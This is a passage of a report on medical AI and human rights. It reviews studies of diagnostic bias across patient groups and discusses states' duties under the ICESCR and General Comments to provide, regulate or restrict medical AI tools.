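Software can also treat patients differently because it takes their sex or race into account. Sex is sometimes a medically sound input. Healthy men usually have higher haemoglobin levels than healthy women, so a tool that ignored sex when testing for anaemia would make more mistakes. Using sex to make the diagnosis more accurate for both men and women has a reasonable and objective justification.

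Race is harder to defend as an input. CERD objects that medical training confuses race with ancestry, and tells states not to rely on racial stereotypes or misinformation in decisions about treatment. One such stereotype, which it traces to slavery, is that people of African descent are more resistant to pain. Even where race is statistically associated with a disease, it may stand in for something a clinic could measure better. If software has to account for skin tone to interpret a photograph, it can estimate the tone from the photograph itself, which is more reliable than inferring it from the race the patient ticked on a form. A ministry should ask the developer what the race variable represents and whether the tool could use that information directly.

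A tool can be unfair even if it receives no data on race. The tool in the district missed 35% of the ill minority patients it tested, though it may never have received any information about ethnicity. Addresses, languages and insurance records can stand in for race. To discover a gap in accuracy between groups, the ministry has to know which group each patient belongs to. Patients should normally decide this for themselves. A hospital can keep their answers for audits and withhold them from the software. The audit will be incomplete if some patients refuse to give this information or use their right, recognised by CERD, to object to the processing of their health data.

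To lower the score that triggers an alarm for minority patients, the software must be given each patient's group at the time of diagnosis. This is differential treatment on the ground of race, and healthy minority patients would get more false alarms. It could still qualify as a special measure if the minority had a say in the decision, as the Committee recommends, and if the ministry ended it once a retrained version worked equally well for both groups.

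## How large are the differences in accuracy between groups of patients?

Tests of real systems have found differences in accuracy between groups of patients that range from undetectable to more than 20 percentage points. A ministry has to know the size of a gap before it can justify or close it. Whether AI narrows or widens existing inequalities also depends on how well doctors serve the same patients, but far fewer studies have measured this.

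### Cost as a stand-in for need

One of the best-known findings comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others with above-average scores.

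The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduced the care Black patients received.

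Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and the care costs $9,000 a year. The other cannot take time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,200. A program that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the second patient lower even if its predictions are perfect, so she has to become sicker than the first to get the same help. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

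The researchers then trained new versions on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a doctor who makes the final decision will remove a bias in the software.

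### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three American collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They counted how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient whose records showed disease. In the collection from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The model often missed disease even more frequently in patients who belonged to two of these groups, for example in Hispanic women compared with White women.

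The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the model leaned towards classifying them as healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them. One likely reason is that the diagnoses used as training labels came from radiologists' reports, so the model could have learned to repeat doctors' oversights. The software that extracted the diagnoses may also have made more mistakes for some groups than for others.

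Differences in how common disease is between groups could also explain part of the pattern. If few young patients in the training data are ill, a model may flag a young person only when the signs of disease are stronger. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger people because fewer of them were ill, an example from real data of the conflict between sensitivity and predictive value.

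The pattern differed in a collection of images from a research hospital that admits patients who have the illnesses it studies. There, the model most often missed disease in men and people over 80, though the result for people over 80 was based on very few images.

### A newer model against three radiologists

Some newer models learn from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, CheXzero, which its developers trained on X-rays and the accompanying reports without separate disease labels. To use it, a doctor enters an X-ray and two sentences, such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia", and the program calculates which sentence fits the X-ray better.

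On 666 X-rays, the model was at least as accurate overall as three radiologists for the three conditions that the researchers examined most closely. But its rates of missed disease differed more between men and women, Black and White patients, and young and old patients than the radiologists' rates did. A hospital that replaced the radiologists with this model could therefore keep its average accuracy while treating patients less equally.

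The comparison with radiologists used only 666 X-rays. If these had the same racial make-up as the collection they came from, about 36 were of Black patients, and fewer still would have shown any one disease. The reported p-values are very small, but they seem to come from resampling the same X-rays a thousand times, which exaggerates the certainty of the results.

The researchers also tested the model on a larger Spanish collection of X-rays but did not compare it with radiologists there. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, though only 102 X-rays showed them. Age made more difference than sex. The gap between adults under 40 and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings.

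### Language models

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by giving it the same written case several times and changing only the description of the patient. Omar, Soffer and colleagues used this method in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025). According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, nine models answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and produced 1.7 million outputs.

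All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. All nine also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with middle or low incomes.

These are differences in advice, which may not be differences in accuracy. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because he has nowhere to recover. But a patient's sexuality is irrelevant to most emergencies, and income is not a medical reason to order a scan. Unnecessary invasive procedures also harm patients, so a group that gets more care in such a test is not necessarily better off.

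Similar problems appear in models developed in China. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance in three of them. Answers from one of the three, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Tests from 2026 are more reassuring about race and sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models up to 56 written cases of people in pain. The cases either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. In the larger of their two studies, the researchers made 1,386 comparisons between the answers for White men and those for other patients. About 69 would look statistically significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for this. Every difference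 in the models' pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

The results for decisions about opioids, which are strong painkillers, are less conclusive. The smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. In an earlier study of human care that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men in pain received an opioid in an emergency department. The smaller study could have missed a gap of that size, so the results do not prove that the models are fairer than doctors.

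The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators have to measure this variation before they attribute a change to race or sex.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested diagnosis directly by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published radiology cases and changing the patient's race and sex. They found significant differences in 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups and concluded that the models were biased. But they did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 significant results.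 The largest racial gap under any one set of conditions was 3.5 percentage points, in favour of Hispanic women over White women. GPT-5 diagnosed 81% to 82% of cases correctly from written descriptions, with no significant difference by race.

Neither 2026 study tested the effects of housing, income or sexuality, so neither undermines the findings on them. Another study that Young and Matthews cited found that language models made harmful changes to emergency priorities because of a patient's homelessness or psychiatric history, but not because of race, language or insurance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can also appear in a model's explanation while its answer stays the same. For example, a model might add an assumption that the patient will not take her medicine, which could influence the next doctor who reads the notes. Young and Matthews did not analyse the explanations.

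### Breast screening

The strongest evidence of equal performance comes from mammography. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and compared it with the first specialist to read each image. They followed the women's records for 39 months, so their figures include cancers that appeared later. The software found 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader found 43.7%, though the software would have recalled slightly more women.

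The difference in accuracy between software and reader did not vary notably with age, ethnicity, breast density or the deprivation of the area where a woman lived. These women were already having their scans read by such readers, so this is good evidence that the software would not widen existing gaps between groups.

The comparison is much less precise for small groups. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's. The study included 1,132 of these women, and at the overall cancer rate about 20 of them would have had cancer, so the difference amounts to roughly one more missed cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) likewise found no notable differences between groups, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Google employees co-wrote the study by Kelly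 and colleagues, and it would be good for independent researchers to repeat it.

### Where the gaps come from

A model may miss signs of disease that look different in a group that is rare in its training data. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review of American imaging studies, treats this as a central concern. The same problem arises when a tool moves to another country. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) discusses X-ray software for former miners in southern Africa, who may have both tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. It warns that accuracy falls when patients differ from the people in a tool's training data, and that marginalised groups usually suffer most.

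More data will not help if the labels are wrong. Training on more insurance claims would only have made the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied better at predicting cost.

Accuracy can also depend on the imaging machine, which is easier to overlook. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program on images from three types of machine in one Swiss screening programme. They found considerable differences, although their sample included only 130 cancers. In the British study, Google's software recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one by the same manufacturer. Such differences become a matter of discrimination if, for example, hospitals in poor districts use the machines on which the software works worst.

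Models can also take shortcuts. A chest X-ray contains traces of a patient's age, sex and race, even though radiologists cannot see all of them. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that, given one X-ray of a Black patient and one of a patient who was not Black, a simple program using CheXzero's internal data could tell which was which about 78% of the time. Three radiologists did little better than guessing. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) notes that nobody has explained how models do this.

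A model can use a patient's age as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among old patients than young ones in the hospital that supplied the training data, the model can learn to recognise age from the image and give old patients higher scores and young patients lower ones. This improves its average accuracy, but a young patient who has the disease must then show clearer signs of it before the model flags her.

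Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that models whose internal data contained more information about patients' age, race or sex also tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since a model can contain such information without using it.

### Do corrections survive a move to another hospital?

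Yang, Zhang and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of ways to correct these differences. Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using standard training and five alternatives. Some gave more weight to small groups. Others penalised a model if a second program could work out a patient's group from the model's internal data.

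The corrections worked well on new patients from the same hospital. With standard training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80. The best corrections closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

They were much less reliable elsewhere. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a disease and a patient characteristic, and tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest on X-rays from other hospitals. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over well, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

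In one example, a model trained on X-rays from California wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, the unchanged model's error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Models that contained the least information about patients' characteristics stayed fairer on average when used in new settings. Removing this information is therefore a sensible precaution for many diseases, but not for diseases such as breast cancer, where sex is a risk factor. For some results, closing the gap in missed disease also made the models' risk scores less reliable for some groups than for others. A score of 30% should mean that 30 in 100 patients with that score are ill, whichever group they belong to.

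Other remedies have had mixed results:

- *Drop the shortcuts* (a 2024 study of image augmentation) found that training with altered versions of medical images made it harder for models to detect race and reduced unfairness.
- Yang, Liu and colleagues added the patient's sex, race or age to the sentences that CheXzero compares with an X-ray. This reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.
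- Kelly and colleagues adjusted the cut-off score after Google's software recalled too many women at two London services. The recall rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one and from 12.3% to 10% at the other, still well above the rate of the first human readers.

Another option is to set a separate cut-off score for each group, but the number of images per group quickly becomes too small. The Boston collection used by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues has about 372,000 images, of which 0.29%, or about 1,080, are of patients recorded as Native. Dividing these by sex and five age bands leaves an average of 108 images per group, only some of which show any given disease.

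Changing what the software predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is the most convincing remedy because it removes the cause, but it is only possible when the cause is known and a better measure exists. In other cases, a ministry needs to test the tool on its own patients and machines, and repeat the test when either changes. It cannot rely on regulators for this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests at hospitals other than those the developer had used.

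### Patients whom the studies leave out

Researchers can only compare groups that hospitals record. Of the five X-ray collections that Yang, Liu and colleagues used, three had no information on race, and the other two sorted patients into Asian, Black, White and "other". The last category combines indigenous patients with everyone else who does not fit the first three. Hospitals also usually record sex as male or female, so imaging studies provide little information about transgender patients.

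Results for disabled patients are almost entirely missing. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how studies of radiology products report results for different patients, but it covered only sex, age, and race or ethnicity. The X-ray and mammography studies do not report whether the software works as well for a woman who cannot stand straight at the machine.

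Accuracy is also hard to measure in small groups. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 60 people who have the disease. At the cancer rate in the British study, that means testing about 3,600 women from the group, more than many hospitals would see in several years. Several hospitals or countries could pool their results, or a health service could recruit more patients from the groups it knows least about.

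## Can a state be obliged to provide medical AI?

Patients may not get a diagnostic tool that is accurate, cheap and equally good for every group, because a health ministry refuses to buy it or a regulator refuses to let anyone sell it. Few scholars have asked whether such a refusal could breach the Covenant. Prince and colleagues make the fullest case that it could.

### The argument for a duty

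Their argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and states must move towards it as fast as their resources allow.
2. Technology raises the standard that people can attain, as vaccines did.
3. AI can raise the standard too, by making existing services more efficient or by making new ones possible.
4. Where AI significantly improves care, or access to care, at a reasonable cost, states therefore have a duty not to restrict it unnecessarily. States that can afford it may also have to invest in it.

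"Efficient AI" includes software that reads scans, sorts emergency patients by urgency or takes over paperwork. "Novel AI" does things that people could not do without it, such as combining a patient's genes, records and habits to predict which treatment will suit her. Most diagnostic tools are efficient AI, because a doctor could read the same scan if there were enough doctors. A state's duty to provide these tools is weaker because, as Prince and colleagues accept, many states may choose another way of getting the same benefit. States have no such alternative to novel AI, but Prince and colleagues describe the breakthroughs they cite, such as AI-designed drugs, as early-stage.

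They also argue that the duty depends on evidence, cost-effectiveness, available resources and other rights, and that AI should not take priority over safe food and water. They expect much of their analysis to apply to high-income countries.

The duty has many conditions, but it still requires a state to give reasons for not providing a tool. In General Comment 14, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights distinguishes a state that is unable to meet its obligations from one that is unwilling. A rich government that ignores a proven and affordable tool, and does nothing else for the patients who need it, would have trouble showing that it was unable.

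The argument needs stronger financial evidence. Prince and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save hospitals 5% to 10% of their costs, and another that AI tools in radiology can return 791% on the investment over five years. These figures measure money saved, which benefits patients only if it is spent on them. A state's duty to provide medical AI also depends on a full analysis of cost-effectiveness, which Prince and colleagues say is beyond the scope of their paper.

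### Bolder and more cautious versions

Prabhakaran and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2022. They wrote that the standard of treatment a government must provide may be quite low in a very poor country. If AI makes care cheaper, a higher standard becomes attainable, and the right to health may turn into "a right to access and benefit from AI services". Their example was software already detecting diabetic eye disease at scale in India.

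They added that richer countries could relieve the shortage of doctors by sharing their wealth, and warned against "technological solutionism", or treating political problems as technical ones. If a district has no nurses because the government does not pay them, software may help patients, but it may also make it easier for the government to continue not paying nurses.

Enrique Santamaría Echeverría was more cautious in a 2023 book chapter. According to Prince and colleagues, he surveyed medical AI tools that could improve health, but also described how inaccurate or biased results, unexplained decisions and threats to privacy could undermine the social side of the right to health. Prince and colleagues reply that these dangers depend on poor regulation, and that their argument covers only tools that improve on existing care, which has its own errors and biases.

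This answers Echeverría in countries with a competent regulator. Many countries lack one, and their patients cannot tell a good tool from a bad one. These countries should probably set up a way to check tools, or rely on another country's checks, before they buy any.

*Artificial intelligence, intellectual property, and human rights*, a study of European health systems, distinguishes two legal positions. Governments owe patients a duty to develop, deliver and regulate health AI in line with medical ethics, and they have no right to obstruct patients' use of it without justification. The rule against obstruction is easier to enforce, because letting a hospital use a tool costs a government much less than buying one for every hospital.

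### What is attainable, and where

Prince and colleagues say that the standard of health is "not relative" and that nobody lowers it for poorer countries. In General Comment 14, however, the Committee says that the "highest attainable standard" takes account of a state's available resources. The two views are compatible if the goal is the same everywhere but what a state must do this year depends on its means. Prince and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also say their arguments apply relative to each country's resources.

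A poor country therefore has a duty to provide an invention only once it can afford to. Screening with AI-read X-rays was poor value when researchers tried it in Malawi, but it might be good value in a richer country.

The comparison with vaccines also has limits. Unlike a vaccine, which protects a person without further treatment, a diagnosis usually helps only if treatment follows. Software is also harder to transfer between countries than vaccines are. Prince and colleagues describe a tool from Singapore that grades spinal scans for lumbar stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can be disabling. They acknowledge that a poorer country would have to train it further on local scans, and might lack the digital records, scanners and technicians to do so.

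### One means among several

A duty to achieve a result does not normally oblige a state to use one particular means. Under General Comment 14, each state has a margin of discretion in choosing the measures that suit its circumstances, and General Comment 25 describes this margin as wide. A ministry that wants more X-rays read could buy software, train radiographers or pay radiologists in another city to read them.

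A state has less freedom to decline medical AI when patients have no other way to get a diagnosis. Prince and colleagues imagine a rural area with no radiologists or spine specialists, where the stenosis tool and everything needed to run it are available at a reasonable price. They conclude that the state ought to provide it. This seems right if the state has no other plan for those patients. If it has a good one, it must still ensure that they are diagnosed, but it can do so without the software.

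Suppose a ministry has $1 million and three possible projects. The figures are invented, and the ministry can also carry out only part of a project, which would produce a proportional share of its benefit.

| | Full cost | Years of healthy life gained | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe wells | $600,000 | 6,000 | $100 |
| More nurses | $500,000 | 2,500 | $200 |
| AI screening | $300,000 | 750 | $400 |

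The ministry gains the most healthy years, 8,000 in total, by building all the wells and spending the remaining $400,000 on nurses. Moving $300,000 from nurses to AI screening would lose 1,500 years and gain 750, so buying the AI would be a mistake. It might also breach the right to health, because the Committee counts the misallocation of public resources as a possible violation.

If the full cost of AI screening fell to $100,000, each healthy year would cost about $133, less than with nurses. The ministry should then buy the wells, the AI and $300,000 worth of nursing, for a total of 8,250 healthy years. The case for AI would also change if the budget rose to $1.4 million, because the ministry could then fund all three projects. A state can therefore become obliged to provide a tool because the tool gets cheaper or the state gets richer, even if the tool has not improved.

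Providing safe water is a core obligation, so there would be a strong case for putting the wells first even if they were worse value.

Prince and colleagues call the choice between AI and basic care a "false dichotomy", because states should pursue every cost-effective means and AI may be the cheapest way to bring basic care to remote places. That is sometimes true, but money a ministry spends on AI can't also be spent on other care. They argue more persuasively that it would be hard to justify AI that slightly improves care in industrialised states if it used up fresh water that more vulnerable people need.

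### Who decides when the evidence is good enough?

Prince and colleagues ask when vaccines stopped being merely recommended and became something people had a right to, but they do not propose a test that would apply to AI. They leave governments to validate individual tools, as governments did with COVID-19 vaccines, and want democratic deliberation to settle conflicts between values. Much of the evidence they cite is about accuracy, such as the 97% accuracy of a monitoring system with a wrist sensor, and does not show that patients became healthier.

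General Comment 14 refers to WHO's definition of essential drugs, so a state can look up which drugs it has to provide. The Comment has no equivalent for diagnostic software. The closest is WHO's conditional recommendation on tuberculosis software. The health ministry of a country with a high rate of tuberculosis should be able to explain why it has not considered such software, but the recommendation is too weak to oblige it to buy any.

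A duty to fund a medical AI tool requires more evidence than a duty to permit it. To let a hospital use a tool, a regulator needs to know that it is reasonably safe and does what the maker claims. Before paying for it nationwide, the government should also compare its benefits with those of other uses of the money, as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does in England. A government could therefore reasonably permit a tool years before it had a duty to fund it.

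### Would the duty favour companies?

A company could use a state's duty to provide medical AI to help sell its own product. Prince and colleagues reply that people would have a claim to a class of tools, not to any one product, just as they can claim pain relief but not Panadol in particular. This distinction works for painkillers because many firms make them. If only one company sells a reliable tool for a disease, a right to the class is in practice a right to that company's product, at the company's price.

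Developers could also cite the duty not to restrict AI unnecessarily whenever a regulator asked for another study. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights offers some protection in General Comment 25. It wants scientists who advise policymakers to disclose conflicts of interest, and it says states must prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines from undermining the right to health. The same reasoning should apply to essential software. The state also owes its duty to patients, so it can fulfil that duty with a publicly funded or open-source model, and a company that loses the contract has no complaint under the right to health.

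### Poor states and help from abroad

A state that cannot afford a useful tool still has duties. According to Prince and colleagues, it should plan for a time when it can and seek international assistance. In General Comment 14, the Committee says that states in a position to help should give economic and technical assistance and, where their resources allow, facilitate access to essential health services in other countries. It also tells states never to restrict another state's supply of medicines and medical equipment as a means of political pressure. A government that cut off a poor country's access to diagnostic software during a trade dispute would arguably break this rule.

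Prince and colleagues suggest that, for AI platforms, assistance may mean no more than keeping them open to users in other countries. This would help a patient with a phone and a question about her medicines, but not a district without an X-ray machine. It also falls short of the help with research and training that the Committee asks for in General Comment 25. For the stenosis tool, such help could mean paying to digitise local scans and train technicians.

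A donor can also distort a poor country's priorities. In the example with three projects, a donor who offered $300,000 for AI screening alone would add 750 healthy years. Without that condition, the same money would pay for the rest of the nurses and two-thirds of the AI screening, adding 1,000 healthy years. The ministry should still accept the offer if the alternative is nothing, provided that running the tool does not take staff and money from its own budget.

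### When a state forbids a tool

A government that does not buy a tool can defend itself by citing its limited resources. A government that forbids hospitals to use it, or makes it very difficult to develop, needs a different defence. Article 4 of the Covenant sets the conditions for limiting a right. As the Committee interprets it in General Comment 25, a limitation must meet four requirements:

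- **Law.** A law must provide for it. An official's private instruction to hospitals would not be enough.
- **General welfare.** Its purpose must be to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". Protecting patients qualifies, but protecting a minister's cousin from competition does not.
- **Compatibility with the right.** It must respect the nature of the right, including the core obligations.
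- **Proportionality.** If several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts rights least. The burdens must not outweigh the benefits.

General Comment 14 adds that the state has the burden of justifying serious restrictions, and that restrictions on public health grounds should be temporary and subject to review.

Prince and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act falls short of this kind of balancing. They follow the legal scholar Martin Ebers in arguing that the Act classifies systems by risk without weighing their benefits, and they say it gives no weight to better access and accuracy. This overstates the problem for diagnostic tools, because the EU's separate medical device regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*,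 Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025) also see AI as a promising way to fulfil the right to health, but they examine the opposite possibility, that the new EU legislation overlooks some human rights concerns.

### The precautionary principle

Regulators often have to act before they know how dangerous a technology is. Under the precautionary principle as stated in the Committee's General Comment 25, people should act to avoid or reduce "unacceptable harm" even without full scientific certainty. Harm is unacceptable if it threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequate regard for the rights of those affected.

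The Committee applies the precautionary principle more readily to the use of science than to research, which can be limited only under Article 4. It says that precaution should not prevent beneficial progress. In controversial cases, it wants the public to be informed of the risks and potential benefits and to decide through open debate whether the risks are acceptable. It recommends impact assessments to identify risks early. *Look before you leap* (2024), an article on states' duties under the right to science, adds that precaution involves a test of necessity and proportionality, as limits on human rights do.

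In the Committee's wording, the principle covers any "action or policy" that may cause unacceptable harm. A policy of keeping a good diagnostic tool out of clinics can threaten lives too, so the wording does not support some people's reading of the principle as "when in doubt, wait". A regulator should therefore consider the possible harm of both approving a tool and delaying it.

### A trial before sale

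Suppose a regulator bans the sale of software that detects a blinding eye disease until the maker completes a one-year clinical trial. If the software works, it will find 300 more patients a year in time to save their sight. If it doesn't, it will wrongly clear 200 patients a year whose disease the existing service would have caught.

The requirement easily meets most of the conditions of Article 4, but proportionality is harder to satisfy. The requirement is set out in law and protects patients. The Committee expressly accepts limits that guarantee the safety and quality of products, and asks states to make every effort to ensure that treatments are evidence-based.

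The trial delays 300 diagnoses if the software works, but prevents 1,000 missed diagnoses if it doesn't and nobody would otherwise have noticed for five years. If the regulator thinks the software works with probability *p*, the trial does more good than harm when 1,000(1 − *p*) > 300*p*, which means when *p* is below about 77%.

If the regulator could approve the software at once, monitor it closely and discover a fault within six months, faulty software would cause only 100 missed diagnoses before the regulator withdrew it. The trial would then be the better choice only if the software had less than a 25% chance of working. The same trial requirement can therefore be proportionate in a country that cannot monitor software in use and excessive in one that can.

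This supports Ho, who favours supervising products throughout their life and argues that overly intrusive regulation is inconsistent with states' obligations under the right to science. But six months may be optimistic, because wrongly cleared patients are hard to count. A regulator that relied on monitoring would have to recheck a sample of all cleared patients to find them.

As a compromise, the regulator could let a randomly chosen half of the clinics use the software for a year while the others wait. Half of the patients would benefit immediately if it worked, and the regulator would still get a fair comparison. If a developer offered such a plan, the regulator would need a good reason to insist on a complete ban during the trial.

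### A restriction on patients' records

Suppose a state forbids hospitals to share a patient's record with an AI developer without the patient's explicit consent. The rule aims to protect privacy, a right under Article 12 of the UDHR. Confidentiality is also part of the right to health, because patients who fear exposure may hide symptoms or avoid care. The conflict is therefore partly between two things patients need from the same health service, confidentiality and the AI tools that their records could help develop.

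A consent rule can make a medical AI tool work less well for the people the rule is meant to protect. Suppose hospitals hold 400,000 scans, 40,000 of them from an ethnic minority with good reason to distrust the authorities. Patients consent to the use of 240,000 scans, but only 12,000 of these come from the minority. The minority's share of the training data falls from 10% to 5%, so the tool may miss more disease in its members.

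In *Confidentiality, public interest, and the human right to science*, a study of English law, Dove (2023) notes this selection bias among several problems with relying on consent. Contacting a very large group of patients can also be impracticable, and some of them will have died. Dove proposes using the right to science as a ground for sharing records without consent, but only in narrow circumstances, mainly for research into serious and imminent threats to the whole population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government issued notices that allowed organisations to use confidential patient information for this kind of purpose.

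Training an ordinary diagnostic tool would rarely qualify. But Dove also describes section 251 approval, a procedure in England and Wales that lets medical researchers use confidential patient information without consent. A state can therefore permit such research through legislation instead of leaving each hospital to decide when the public interest overrides a patient's confidentiality.

Under Article 4, the state would have to consider whether a milder rule could protect patients about as well. One probably could for chest X-rays, since hospitals could remove names, let patients opt out, and require developers to train their software on the hospital's computers without taking copies. Requiring each patient's explicit consent would then be hard to justify for X-rays, but much easier to justify for psychiatric notes or genetic data, which can identify a person even without a name.

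Precaution also matters more here than with the eye software, because a regulator can withdraw a faulty tool but nobody can make a leaked psychiatric record secret again.

### Patients who want a human doctor

A state's duty to offer medical AI would not oblige patients to accept it. General Comment 25 says that states must guarantee everyone the right to choose or refuse treatment with full knowledge of its risks and benefits, subject only to limits that satisfy Article 4. To give informed consent to a diagnostic tool, a patient should know that software will read the scan, roughly how often it is wrong, and whether a person will check the result. She does not need to know how the software was built, any more than she needs to know how an X-ray machine works.

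The right to refuse medical AI is worth little if the only alternative is no diagnosis. A poor state cannot promise everyone a specialist, but it may be able to offer one to the few who refuse the software. In the hypothetical district where a tool tests 9,000 people a year, 450 would need a specialist if one in twenty refused. The district's specialists can examine 3,000 people a year, so they could see all 450 and still spend most of their time on other patients.

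Prince and colleagues discuss the concern that AI will produce different standards of care, with doctors for some communities and software for others. They also mention Daus's argument that relying on AI in remote communities could damage patients' self-respect, particularly if the software is racially biased. Prince and colleagues reply that a slightly lower standard can be acceptable if many more people get care they would otherwise go without. That is a good reason to start with software where there are no doctors, but not to stop recruiting doctors. A ministry that accepts the lower standard should therefore set a date for reviewing it.

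Efficiency creates a similar problem in places that do have doctors. A hospital might use the time a tool saves to add patients to a doctor's list. This may be right when many people are waiting, but some patients will find their care worse as a result.

### Health workers' jobs

The Covenant also recognises the right to work, in Article 6, and software that reads scans could put radiologists and technicians out of work. The Committee's General Comment 25 proposes retraining and help finding new work as the remedy for such losses. It does not suggest that states should keep useful technology out of hospitals to save jobs. Such a ban would probably fail the proportionality test, since retraining protects workers without depriving patients of better diagnosis.

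In much of the world, the more pressing problem is a shortage of staff. Prince and colleagues cite a 2016 WHO estimate that by 2030 the world would have 18 million fewer health workers than universal health coverage requires. Where staff are scarce, AI would mostly fill gaps, at least at first. But General Comment 14's definition of an available health service includes trained staff on domestically competitive salaries, so a ministry could not meet its obligations by buying software and letting the workforce shrink. The ministry also has a core obligation under the right to science to train health professionals in using modern technology, so it should budget for training along with the tool.

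## Which procedures and complaints can put these rights into effect?

Ruth, an imaginary patient, shows a nurse at a public hospital a dark patch on the sole of her foot. The nurse photographs it, and an AI tool rates it as low risk. Ten months later a dermatologist diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and it has already spread. Nobody at the hospital knows that the tool detects 90% of melanomas in patients with light skin but only 65% in patients with dark skin, like Ruth.

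Ruth lives in an EU country that lets people complain to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, as Germany, Italy and Spain do, so she has more options than most patients worldwide. Some procedures might have revealed the gap in accuracy before the nurse took the photograph, and others might get her compensation now. Most of them focus on harm, and few record how the tool has helped other patients.

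### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state, so Ruth cannot rely on the convention yet.

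The convention would oblige its parties to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights. It leaves them some choice over how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to such companies, and the EU plans to do so through its AI Act.

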